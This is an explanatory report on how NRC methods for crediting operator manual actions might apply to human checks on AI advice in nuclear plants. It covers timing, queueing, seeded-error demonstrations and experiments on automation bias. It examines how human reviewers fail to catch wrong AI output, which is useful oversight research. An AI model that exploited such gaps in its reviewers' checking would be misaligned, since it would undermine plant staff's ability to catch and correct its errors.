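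The NRC accepts the operator's action if a human factors evaluation has validated it as feasible and reliable, the same two tests as in NUREG-1852. The operator's equipment must also be unlikely to fail from the same defect. For example, manual controls should connect downstream of anything the defect could disable, because a command that passes through the failed software might never reach the pump.

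The control room must also have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, such as stopping the chain reaction and cooling the core. These must be independent of the digital system and different enough from it that one defect is unlikely to affect both. They don't have to be hardwired or safety-grade. A plant may propose another arrangement if it is about as safe.

Independent displays matter because software failures can mislead operators. The NRC describes a case in which only part of the emergency cooling system starts but the panel shows that all of it has. Operators might take longer to understand and correct this than a complete failure to start, so a plant that timed its crew only on a complete failure could underestimate the time needed to diagnose a partial one.

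The time analysis can be less pessimistic than for a fire. The NRC considers these software failures less likely than the accidents a plant must be designed for, so analysts may use realistic assumptions about the reactor's power, temperatures and available equipment. When a software failure coincides with a fault expected during the plant's lifetime, the resulting radiation dose must not exceed 10 percent of the guideline value, and the reactor's cooling boundary must not break. Operators have to act early enough to keep the plant within those limits.

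The NRC refers reviewers to Chapter 18 of its *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* for the validation. The current version, from December 2016, incorporates a formerly separate appendix on crediting operators after digital failures. The chapter requires enough margin between the time available and the time required. The NRC also uses it for other changes that affect operators' tasks, timing or workload, such as replacing an automatic action with a manual one.

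The acceptance criteria in Branch Technical Position 7-19 contain no 30-minute threshold, so a plant can credit an operator who has less than 30 minutes to act, provided that the action comes "within an acceptable timeframe" and passes the validation. The criteria do not settle whether Chapter 18, which governs the detailed time analysis, also allows this.

### One action under each rule

The relief valve action, with 9 minutes demonstrated and 20 available, shows how far the rules differ. The table shows how each rule would treat an action with the same times, based on time alone.

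| Rule | Test of the times | Crews timed | Are 9 and 20 minutes enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUREG-1852, with a factor of two | Twice the demonstrated time fits | At least one | Yes, with 2 minutes to spare |
| ANSI/ANS-58.8, earlier editions | The time available is at least the prescribed minimum | None for this test | Only if the minimum is 20 minutes or less |
| Information Notice 97-78 | The action and recovery from a credible error fit | No number given | Yes, if recovery adds no more than 11 minutes |
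| NUREG-1764, Level II | A realistic walkthrough fits | At least one | Yes |
| NUREG-1764, Level I | The crews' times fit | More than one | Not until another crew has also succeeded |
| Branch Technical Position 7-19 | Validation shows that operators can act in time | Depends on the validation | Possibly, if the margin is sufficient |

The earlier editions of ANSI/ANS-58.8 give no credit for the crew's 9-minute time. If the prescribed minimum were 30 minutes, the action would fail even though the crew finished with 11 minutes left. This rule guards against a plant timing its best crew on a good day, but it also ignores the best evidence about the job.

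Under NUREG-1764, a reviewer would probably choose Level I or II for pulling fuses to keep relief valves shut, because the NRC's list of potentially important actions includes a different action with a closely related purpose, closing the block valve behind a relief valve that has stuck open. If the reviewer chose Level I and a second crew took 14 minutes, both crews would still be within the 20 minutes available. But applying a factor of two to the slower crew's time would require 28 minutes. The action could therefore pass the most thorough review in NUREG-1764 and fail the test usually applied to fires.

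The plant could not use the same 9 minutes for a software failure, because five of them are for detecting and locating a fire, and a software fault sets off no fire alarm. The crew would have to recognize the fault from a display that the failed system doesn't control, and the plant would have to time that diagnosis separately. The fuse cabinet is also outside the control room, so the action might back up one function without meeting the separate requirement for control room displays and controls.

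The rules also differ on how conservative the 20-minute estimate should be. For fires, Appendix A of NUREG-1852 calls for the most conservative estimate, while for software failures a realistic one is enough. If a realistic analysis of the same plant gave 26 minutes, the operator would have 17 minutes to spare after a software failure but only 11 after a fire. The NRC justifies the more lenient treatment by the rarity of these software failures. That is a weak reason to give operators less protection against delay, because the NRC also acknowledges that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely the failures are.

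The digital rule is stricter about the information operators rely on. Under NUREG-1852, a plant decides which instruments each action requires. For digital systems, the NRC normally expects a permanent set of independent displays and controls for the most important functions, regardless of which actions the plant wants to credit.

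## Applying the method to human checks on machine advice

The nuclear rules credit operators for actions that make up for failed or burned equipment. A plant might also want credit for having a person check a machine's advice for errors before anyone acts on it. The plant would have to show that the reviewer can finish in time and will usually find an error if there is one. NUREG-1852 gives a good deal of guidance on timing but less on whether the reviewer will find errors.

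### What AI does in nuclear plants

By October 2026, nearly all of the 94 American power reactors had been offered AI tools, and most had accepted them, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The tools mostly handle documents. Plants must record how they respond to every potential problem, even a crack in the sidewalk, and their staff use language models to search those records and prepare government filings. One supplier, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 American partners.

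Another supplier, Atomic Canyon, launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) across the fleet in August 2026. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), the company developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute. The Nuclear Energy Institute had argued with the NRC over manual actions 20 years earlier. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two parts of NIVA, one that uses industry and NRC documents, including NUREG reports, to answer plain-language questions, and another that finds past events similar to one the user describes.

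A third part, for troubleshooting, was still in development at the launch. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, slides for an NRC symposium, describes its purpose as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". The slides carry a warning that every screenshot in them shows unverified output. Troubleshooting plans are closer to plant operation than document searches are, because someone may turn the wrong valve if a plan names it and nobody notices the error.

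IEEE Spectrum stressed that the output of both companies' models goes to people and that plants keep the models well away from operations. That separation may be hard to keep. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, defines the control loop as everything that directly influences the plant's state in real time, including the operators. A search of past events is outside the loop when an engineer uses it to plan improvements, but inside it when the plant connects the search to a system that advises operators during a shift. Maintenance advice can also affect the plant later, because bad maintenance can leave a hidden fault that shows up only when the plant needs the equipment.

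Some developers are aiming for the control room directly. Argonne National Laboratory has built a diagnostic tool called PRO-AID to help operators run plants, and plans to offer it to new plants and perhaps older ones, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*

### What regulators have said about people and AI

In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, NRC human factors psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) expect operators of advanced reactors to supervise automation more and handle equipment less. They warn that operators can make errors by trusting automation too much or too little, that long quiet periods may end in a sudden rush of work, and that operators may lose skills they seldom use. These warnings concern automation in general, but they apply at least as well to someone who reviews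 AI advice all day.

Morrow and Hughes Green also describe Part 53, the NRC's licensing rule for advanced reactors, which was completed in 2026. It requires designs to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles" wherever people carry out or support safety functions. To validate a design, the applicant must show that operators perform well in realistic normal and abnormal scenarios. The agency is also updating its guidance on changes to important human actions, the subject of NUREG-1764. In May 2026 it published a study of autonomous operation, listed in NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026).

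Nobody appears to have published a nuclear safety case that credits a human check on an AI system's advice. The closest work is a British project described in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Regulators and companies drafted parts of mock assurance cases for using AI to read X-ray images of welds and to sort radioactive waste. ONR's funding proposal listed an operator's independent check of the AI's verdicts as an example of an issue to explore. The project found no fundamental conflict between the proposed uses and existing rules, but its findings are not a formal regulatory position.

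ONR says that where a person keeps the final decision, the safety case has to consider how relying on AI could erode that person's skills and awareness. It also says that some outputs are much easier to check than others. A reviewer can look at an X-ray and see whether the marked defect is there, but has no such simple way to check a general-purpose model's answer.

An earlier British exercise, ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, included an AI system for assessing whether plant structures were sound. According to the trade magazine Operations Engineer, the participants initially assumed that the system's output could not affect the plant unless a person acted on it. This restriction is useful because it ensures that somebody sees the advice, but that person may not notice when the advice is wrong.

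### A proposed translation

None of these works applies NUREG-1852 to AI, so the following translation is a proposal that no regulator has endorsed.

| In NUREG-1852 | For a human check |
|---|---|
| Cue | The advice reaches the reviewer |
| Harm | The plant acts on wrong advice, or acts on correct advice too late |
| Time available | From the cue to the last moment when the reviewer can still prevent the harm |
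| Time required | Waiting for the reviewer, reading, verifying, deciding, and blocking or correcting the advice |
| Staffing | Enough qualified reviewers for the busiest period, free of conflicting duties |
| Indications | Information that does not depend on the AI system or share its faults |
| Equipment and communications | A working way to stop the advice and tell the people who would have followed it |
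| Procedures and training | What to verify, when to reject, and what to do instead |
| Demonstration | Timed reviews of realistic advice, some of it deliberately wrong |

The cue for a check depends on which items the reviewer has to check. If the reviewer checks every item, the advice is the cue, just as the fire alone triggers a preventive action. Checking only items that look odd is more like a reactive action and has the same weakness, because plausible wrong advice gives the reviewer no reason to start. Requiring a check of every item would therefore give a plant a better case for credit, although it takes far more of the reviewer's time.

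Acting on machine advice can be as dangerous as waiting, whereas when a fire has closed a valve, the danger is that nobody reopens it. The plant therefore has to decide what happens to advice that nobody has checked by the deadline. If the advice takes effect anyway, a slow reviewer lets errors through. If the plant holds the advice until someone approves it, a wrong instruction does no damage in the meantime, but a correct instruction to start a pump may come too late to help. The safety case should state which rule applies, because the consequences of a delay depend on it.

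The NRC separates the time for diagnosing the need for an action from the time for carrying it out. For pulling a fuse, the two times are similar. Wolf Creek estimated the diagnosis time from drills and procedures and did not time diagnosis and action together. A human check on machine advice is almost all diagnosis, so a plant seeking credit for one would have to include diagnosis in the timed exercise.

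For staffing, the plant would count reviewers the way it counts operators for manual actions, and a person on the fire brigade could not also be the only reviewer. The reviewer must also be able to judge the advice. ONR wants operators to know what an AI system is for, where its limits are and how it fails. Reviewers would need enough practice without the system to reach their own answer.

Independent information is probably the hardest criterion to meet. Suppose a faulty sensor shows low pressure, and an AI system cites that reading when it recommends closing a relief valve. A reviewer who looks at a gauge fed by the same sensor will find the recommendation sensible. Checking pressure against subcooling fails in the same way when one signal feeds both. The NRC already asks for independent displays when a plant relies on operators after a digital failure, and a reviewer of AI advice needs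 them for the same reason.

A document assistant can also mislead by missing a relevant record. If it answers from five retrieved records, the reviewer can open them and check whether the answer matches, but can't tell from them whether a sixth, more relevant record exists. Finding out requires a separate search, which adds to the time required.

A clear explanation from the AI system helps only with the first kind of checking. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes an exercise in which regulators, operators and developers considered a hypothetical system that detects anomalies in live plant data. They concluded that explainability is not enough where the safety stakes are high and that plants still need defense in depth. Bye asks whether humans can exercise oversight without insight.

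Bye thinks that methods of human reliability analysis can still work with AI if they start from the person's role, because the role matters more than the technology behind the screen. As far as the reviewer is concerned, that is a reasonable answer to the objection that AI is too different from valves and breakers for the method to carry over. But it hardly addresses the errors the reviewer has to find, and a language model can produce errors that no designer listed in advance.

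### One reviewer and a queue

Suppose a reviewer needs 4 minutes to verify a piece of advice and the plant must act on it within 10 minutes. The numbers in this example are invented. The time available is 2.5 times the time required, so the check passes the factor-of-two test.

Now suppose that the reviewer receives 12 items an hour, arriving independently at random. The work takes 48 minutes of each hour, which leaves 12 minutes free. But the items sometimes arrive close together, and the later ones have to wait. If every check takes the same time and the reviewer handles the items in order, queueing theory gives the average wait as

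average wait = ρS / [2(1 − ρ)]

where S is the time per check and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use. Here S is 4 minutes and ρ is 0.8, so the average wait is 0.8 × 4 / 0.4, or 8 minutes. Adding the check itself brings the average total to 12 minutes, 2 minutes past the deadline.

The wait falls quickly with fewer items.

| Items per hour | Share of reviewer's time in use | Average wait (minutes) | Average total (minutes) | Share of items finished after 10 minutes |
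|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 6 | 40% | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5% |
| 9 | 60% | 3 | 7 | 18% |
| 12 | 80% | 8 | 12 | 46% |

At 12 items an hour, slightly more than half still meet the deadline, because a few very long waits pull the average up. To keep late items down to about 1 percent, the plant could send this reviewer no more than three an hour. A manager who saw the reviewer idle for 48 minutes of every hour might well assign more work, and could not tell from the stopwatch result of 4 minutes that this would make more items late.

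The time required for a check should be measured under the workload of the busiest hour, not with a single item and an idle reviewer. Similarly, for manual actions, plants already have to add up one operator's tasks and have enough staff for the most demanding fire.

Even the table may be too optimistic, because items of advice are unlikely to arrive independently of one another during a plant disturbance. Bye notes that floods of alarms have been a problem in process industries for decades and suggests that AI might help to filter them. If a disturbance produced five items of advice at once, a reviewer who started immediately would finish them after 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 minutes. Three of the five would be late, even if little other advice had arrived that day.

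A second reviewer would greatly reduce the share of items that are late. If each reviewer took a random half of the 12 items, about 5 percent would be late, and sharing one queue could lower that further. The plant could also put the most urgent items first or limit how much advice the system gives.

Shortening each check is the cheapest remedy and also the most worrying. If the reviewer cut each check from 4 minutes to 3, the share of late items would fall from 46 percent to 8 percent without any new hiring. The records would show the improvement in punctuality but not which verification step the reviewer had dropped.

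### Late checks and missed errors

Wrong advice can get past a reviewer who runs out of time or one who finishes and approves it. If unchecked advice takes effect at the deadline, the chance that the check fails is

P(failure given wrong advice) = P(late) + (1 − P(late)) × P(miss)

where P(miss) is the chance that a reviewer who finishes in time overlooks the error. This has the same form as the NRC's formula in IDHEAS-ECA.

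With a P(late) of 0.01 and a P(miss) of 0.30, the probability that the check fails is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30, or 0.307. Eliminating lateness would lower it only to 0.30. Doubling the time available, hiring more reviewers and buying faster screens would therefore reduce it by less than one percentage point, unless the reviewers also used the time to find more errors. Halving P(miss) would lower it to about 0.16.

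Lateness matters more for the overloaded reviewer. At 12 items an hour, P(late) is about 0.46 and the check fails about 62 percent of the time, so adding staff is the obvious first step. But once reviewers can keep up with the queue, nearly all the remaining failures are misses.

If the plant instead holds unchecked advice, only the second term of the formula applies. The overloaded reviewer then lets through only about 16 percent of wrong advice, compared with 30 percent for a reviewer with plenty of time, because nearly half of the wrong advice expires before anyone reads it. Nearly half of the correct advice expires too, so reporting only the share of wrong advice let through would make the overloaded reviewer, the plant's worst, appear to be its best.

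The formula also limits how much credit a check can get. A check with a failure probability of 0.307 stops about two errors in three. Bye notes that AI engineers may talk of systems that are right 94 percent of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. If 6 percent of advice is wrong and the check misses 30.7 percent of those errors, the plant still acts on wrong advice about 1.8 percent of the time. To reduce the error rate from 6 percent to one in a million per item, the reviewer could miss only about one error in 60,000.

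No plant could demonstrate that, so the safety case can't depend on a human check alone where the consequences are severe. Bye would limit the AI system's inputs and outputs and keep conventional safety systems as a backup. A check that stops two errors in three could usefully add to that protection, much like Wolf Creek's leftover Thermo-Lag.

### Putting wrong advice into the demonstration

Suppose a plant demonstrates the check with 20 items of advice, all of them correct. A reviewer who approves each one after 30 seconds without verifying anything will get every answer right and have a time margin of a factor of 20. A careful colleague who takes 4 minutes will look worse because the margin is smaller. The exercise measures P(late) but gives no information about P(miss), which accounts for nearly all of the 0.307.

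Manual actions have less of this problem. If an operator closes the wrong valve, the flow doesn't change and the control room crew can see that something has gone wrong. But when a reviewer approves wrong advice, the approval looks like any other. Misses can be counted reliably only if someone else knows beforehand which items are wrong, so the demonstration has to include seeded errors (wrong advice planted by the organizers).

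Seeding would also expose automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent scrutiny. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row may read the next one less carefully, and this shows only when a recommendation is wrong.

Airports have used a similar practice for more than 20 years. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag during ordinary work. The screener doesn't know when a test image will appear. A screener who spots a threat presses a button, and the software shows whether the object was artificial. If the screener clears a bag with a test image, a message reports the miss. The security service collects the results by screener and type of threat and uses them to plan training.

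The practice directly counts misses under normal working conditions, which a classroom test can't do. But screeners are tested on the threats someone thought to put in the image library, so a good score is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar one. Using the practice to test human checks on AI advice would have the same weakness.

Bye suggests a related approach as "a wild idea", in which operators would receive good and bad advice in random order, with a language model's tendency to make things up as a source of the bad advice. The aim is to keep people active rather than passively monitoring. The approach would measure reliability only if someone had sorted the good advice from the bad in advance, because nobody could mark the reviewer's answers without knowing which advice was wrong.

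A plant would also need more caution than an airport. A screener who misses the gun in a test image puts nobody in danger because the gun doesn't exist, but an operator might carry out a planted instruction to close a valve. The first demonstrations should therefore take place in a simulator, where NUREG-1852 already calls for control room crews to be shown the signs of a fire. If the plant later seeded errors into live work, the system would have to withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer had decided, before the advice reached anyone else.

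The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, including advice that leaves out a necessary step and advice that rests on a faulty reading. The best source is probably a log of mistakes that staff have caught, although it will contain too few of the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. The plant should also count how often reviewers reject correct advice, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error but make the AI system useless.

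Planted items also take time to review. If the plant added one for every 20 real items, the busy reviewer's load would rise from 12 items an hour to 12.6, and the average wait would rise from 8 minutes to 10.5. The wait would barely change for a reviewer with a lighter load.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how often reviewers miss them. If reviewers missed 30 out of 100, the true miss rate would plausibly lie between about 22 and 40 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that they miss no more than 5 percent would require them to catch 59 planted errors in a row. With one planted error for every 20 real items and 4 minutes per check, that would take about 83 hours of reviewing, whereas the same number of fire demonstrations would take decades.

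The evidence might not last as long, however, because a supplier can replace a model overnight, while a handwheel changes little between drills. ONR warns that planned upgrades and gradual shifts in the data can change an AI system's behavior enough to invalidate earlier claims about it, though it doesn't think every change calls for complete revalidation. If a new version makes different kinds of errors, the reviewers' score on the old ones is no longer good evidence, and the plant has to insert new errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

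## Evidence on whether more time makes human checks reliable

Extra time helps a reviewer catch wrong advice only if the reviewer spends it on something that would reveal the error. Experiments, mostly from 2025 and 2026, with doctors, programmers and members of the public suggest that reviewers often spend the time on something else or don't use it.

Automation bias is an old finding, first described in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of even the very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 percent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Results from hospitals and software companies are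 therefore only a rough guide to the bias in a control room.

### What the nuclear experiments cover

Trials that count how often nuclear operators catch wrong AI advice are hard to find. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new operators. A system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event cut both their errors and their decision time by 25 percent. This measures how much good advice helps, and the description includes no cases in which the system was wrong.

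Andersen et al. (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, studied how procedures influenced the decisions of five crews of licensed operators in simulated emergencies that went beyond those procedures. The study was not about machine advice. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, noted that AI models diagnose plant conditions well but that there has been little discussion of how to present the results to operators.

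The NRC acknowledges that much of the basis for its human factors guidance comes from other fields, such as aviation and defense, and only a limited amount from experiments in nuclear settings.

### Checking against the clock

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model, which made substantial errors on about half of the images. In each round, a countdown limited them to 10 seconds per image for half of the images.

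The researchers counted how often participants who had been right alone went wrong along with the AI. An assessment counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. Participants made this kind of error in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7 percent each. But the countdown made participants rely on the AI more, and their errors in these cases were larger, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it.

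The 7 percent is a share of all 280 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it is not a miss rate. Some of the changes may also be ordinary inconsistency between estimates made two weeks apart. With only 19 cases on each side, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, removing the time pressure did not reduce the number of times experts gave up a correct answer.

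*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports a similar result with 129 members of the public, who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and answered, then saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system and gave a final answer. The system was wrong on 6 of the 78 pairs, two at each viewing time, and participants knew its overall accuracy.

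Participants changed their answers more often after 2 seconds of viewing than after 10. When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict cut their accuracy by 44 percent after 2 seconds and by 31 percent after 10. The difference was not statistically significant, and two wrong verdicts per condition are too few to show whether time pressure caused it.

The photographs were also gone before the verdict appeared, so the longer viewing time could help people form their own opinion beforehand but not check the verdict. In both experiments, hurried people relied more on the machine, but neither experiment showed that unhurried people reliably reject its mistakes.

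### Unhurried reviewers and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a check closer to the kind a plant would want to credit. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills each did six short tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the built-in tests fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the built-in tests did not detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they decided for themselves when to move on.

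They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In the missed-error formula for human checks, that would make P(miss) about 0.61, roughly twice the 0.30 assumed in the earlier example.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time is a result of finding the defect, because someone who finds one then has to correct it and test the code again. The researchers also did not assign the times, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have led participants to catch the defects they missed.

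The researchers also traced how far each check got. Participants saw their results for the first three tasks before they started the second round.

| How far the check got | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
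| Fixed it, including two found by other routes | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but much of it could not have found the errors. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. A reviewer who only reran an example without a refund would not find it, however long they spent.

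About the same share of participants did extra checks in the second round, so the improvement did not come from more people checking. Their checks were better aimed, and they understood the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, with catch rates from 8 to 75 percent.

Participants were also usually confident when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks. This is a serious problem for a time margin, because a reviewer who feels certain after six minutes has no reason to use the remaining six minutes.

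### Making people stop and think

A plant could require reviewers to use the extra time. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In AI research, a common version requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the machine's.

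In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in an AI system had risen above 8 out of 10 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing its recommendation before deciding. The pause reduced over-reliance and improved their final decisions. This is direct evidence that added time can help, at least when people are most inclined to accept the recommendation.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews a study in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The face matching experiment also had a forcing function, since participants committed to an answer first. In the 774 trials in which the system was wrong, they still switched from a correct answer to the system's answer 138 times.

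Longer thought may also make people reject good advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong, but less likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right. The participants chose how long to take, so the link may not be causal. If it is, slowing down a plant's reviewers would lead them to stop more correct instructions as well as more wrong ones.

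The forcing functions that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones that people find frustrating. Forcing functions also lengthen the queue. For the overloaded reviewer in the earlier example, who does 12 four-minute checks an hour, a 10-second pause on each item would raise the average wait from 8 minutes to 10.4.

A plant might instead let reviewers answer "not sure" and hold the advice until someone else has looked at it, but reviewers may not use this option enough. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who see AI advice become less willing to admit that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

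### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous, without AI advice. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51 percent of those images, although they knew the proportion in advance. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

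Combining seven students' answers by majority vote raised the miss rate at 10 percent prevalence. If most people miss something, a majority vote will usually miss it too.

Instead of using a majority vote, a plant could let either of two reviewers stop the advice. If each missed 51 percent of errors independently, both would miss about 26 percent. The real figure would probably be higher, because an error that looks plausible to one reviewer is likely to look plausible to the other. Two reviewers would also block correct advice more often than one would.

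Epping and colleagues tested another remedy on a platform where people label medical images. The platform mixes in images with known answers and tells people how they did on them. Among the ordinary images, 20 percent showed cancerous cells. Raising the share of cancerous images among those with known answers from 20 to 50 percent led people to miss fewer cancerous images among the ordinary ones. This supports planting errors in reviewers' normal work to prevent misses as well as measure them.

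It also means that a demonstration full of planted errors may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in normal use. In the programming experiment, a third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third had a visible one. In *EduPanel* (2026), where experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, about a quarter of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of these and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ones. If a plant's system is wrong once in 50 items, its reviewers could well do worse than people who meet an error every few minutes. But trained plant staff might do better than volunteers, so a plant would have to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors, with errors appearing about as often as they normally do.

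Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants in the programming experiment fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the difference means little. Fading alertness would still matter, because a good AI system produces long runs of correct advice.

### Heavier workloads and the revert rate

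*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined reviewers' workload at a software company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled. The total number of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold from its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

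The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of changes that received automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful work, and most of their additional reviews were approvals without comment.

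The lighter review didn't noticeably harm the product. The share of reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This could mean that the lost human review had not been catching much, which may be true for some routine changes.

But the revert rate depends on more than the quality of review:

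share reverted = share with a defect × share of defects that review misses × share of missed defects that staff later notice and undo

Suppose that 10 percent of changes have a defect, review misses 30 percent of defects, and staff later revert half of the defects it missed. The revert rate is then 1.5 percent. If better AI halves the share of changes with a defect, but the share of defects that review misses doubles to 60 percent, the revert rate is still 1.5 percent.

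A steady revert rate is good evidence that there was no wave of obvious failures, because staff would have noticed them and reverted the changes. But it doesn't count defects that nobody has found or that developers repaired without undoing the whole change. He and colleagues similarly note that their measures miss hidden defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people used to catch. The company would have had to plant errors to learn how many its human reviewers miss.

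The drop in review probably has more to do with the volume of changes than with AI having written them. At this company, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often, with a median gap of 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor.

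### Better information instead of more time

In 35 tasks of the programming experiment, participants produced evidence that could reveal the silent defect, and they fixed the defect in 26 of them (74 percent). In the other 36 tasks, they fixed it in two (6 percent). Better programmers are more likely both to think of a revealing test and to repair the code, so the evidence doesn't explain the whole gap. But the gap is very large, and participants rarely fixed the defect without such evidence.

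The face matching results fit this, since people with good grounds for their own answer mostly kept it. Participants who had felt certain followed the system's wrong verdict 7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for those who had been guessing.

None of these experiments directly compared giving people more time with giving them an independent source of information, but studies of AI explanations suggest the same conclusion. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to confirm independently. Placing a gauge with its own sensor beside the reviewer's screen might therefore improve checks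 more than giving the reviewer another ten minutes.

Extra time can also help by bringing new information. In *Shadow operator* (2023), two operators used a simulator of an air separation plant, which splits air into oxygen and other gases. The software running the simulated plant made mistakes by design, and the operators had to take over. They did, but never sooner than 114 seconds after a mistake, because its effects took a while to appear. Waiting was useful because the plant kept producing new evidence. It would be much less useful to someone rereading a maintenance plan with a missing step.

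Good information doesn't guarantee the right action. In five of the 35 programming tasks, participants had the revealing result but failed to recognize it. In a simulation described in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors read breast images alongside wrong AI risk estimates. For 19 percent of the images they categorized correctly, they still followed the AI when deciding what to do with the patient. A plant that tested only whether its reviewers could spot an error would miss this kind of failure.

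### How checking advice differs from a fire action

An operator who goes to close a valve after a fire usually has more help than a person who reviews advice.

| | Manual action after a fire | Check on machine advice |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts it | An alarm or an unwanted change in the plant | The arrival of advice, which may look the same whether it is right or wrong |
| Instructions | A written procedure for that fire | A list of things to verify, which may not cover the error |
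| Sign of success | The valve's position, the flow or a report from the control room | Often none until someone has acted on the advice |
| Main use of extra time | Walking, fetching tools and correcting visible mistakes | Looking for evidence, if the reviewer sees a reason to |

The contrast has exceptions. A reactive action can depend on a false but believable reading, and a crew that trusts the reading is much like a programmer with a silent defect. Some advice is also easy to check, such as a claim about a single gauge. But delay accounts for a much larger share of what can go wrong in operating a valve than in checking advice.

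NUREG-1852 never relied on time alone, which is a fair defense of the method. It also requires training, a demonstration, and indications that show what is happening. The defense is strongest for indications. If an AI system's wrong advice conflicts with a reading that doesn't depend on the system, the plant can show the reviewer that reading and require a comparison with the advice. The experiments here are consistent with the NRC's rule for human reliability analysis, which credits extra time for correcting a mistake only if something in the plant reveals the mistake.

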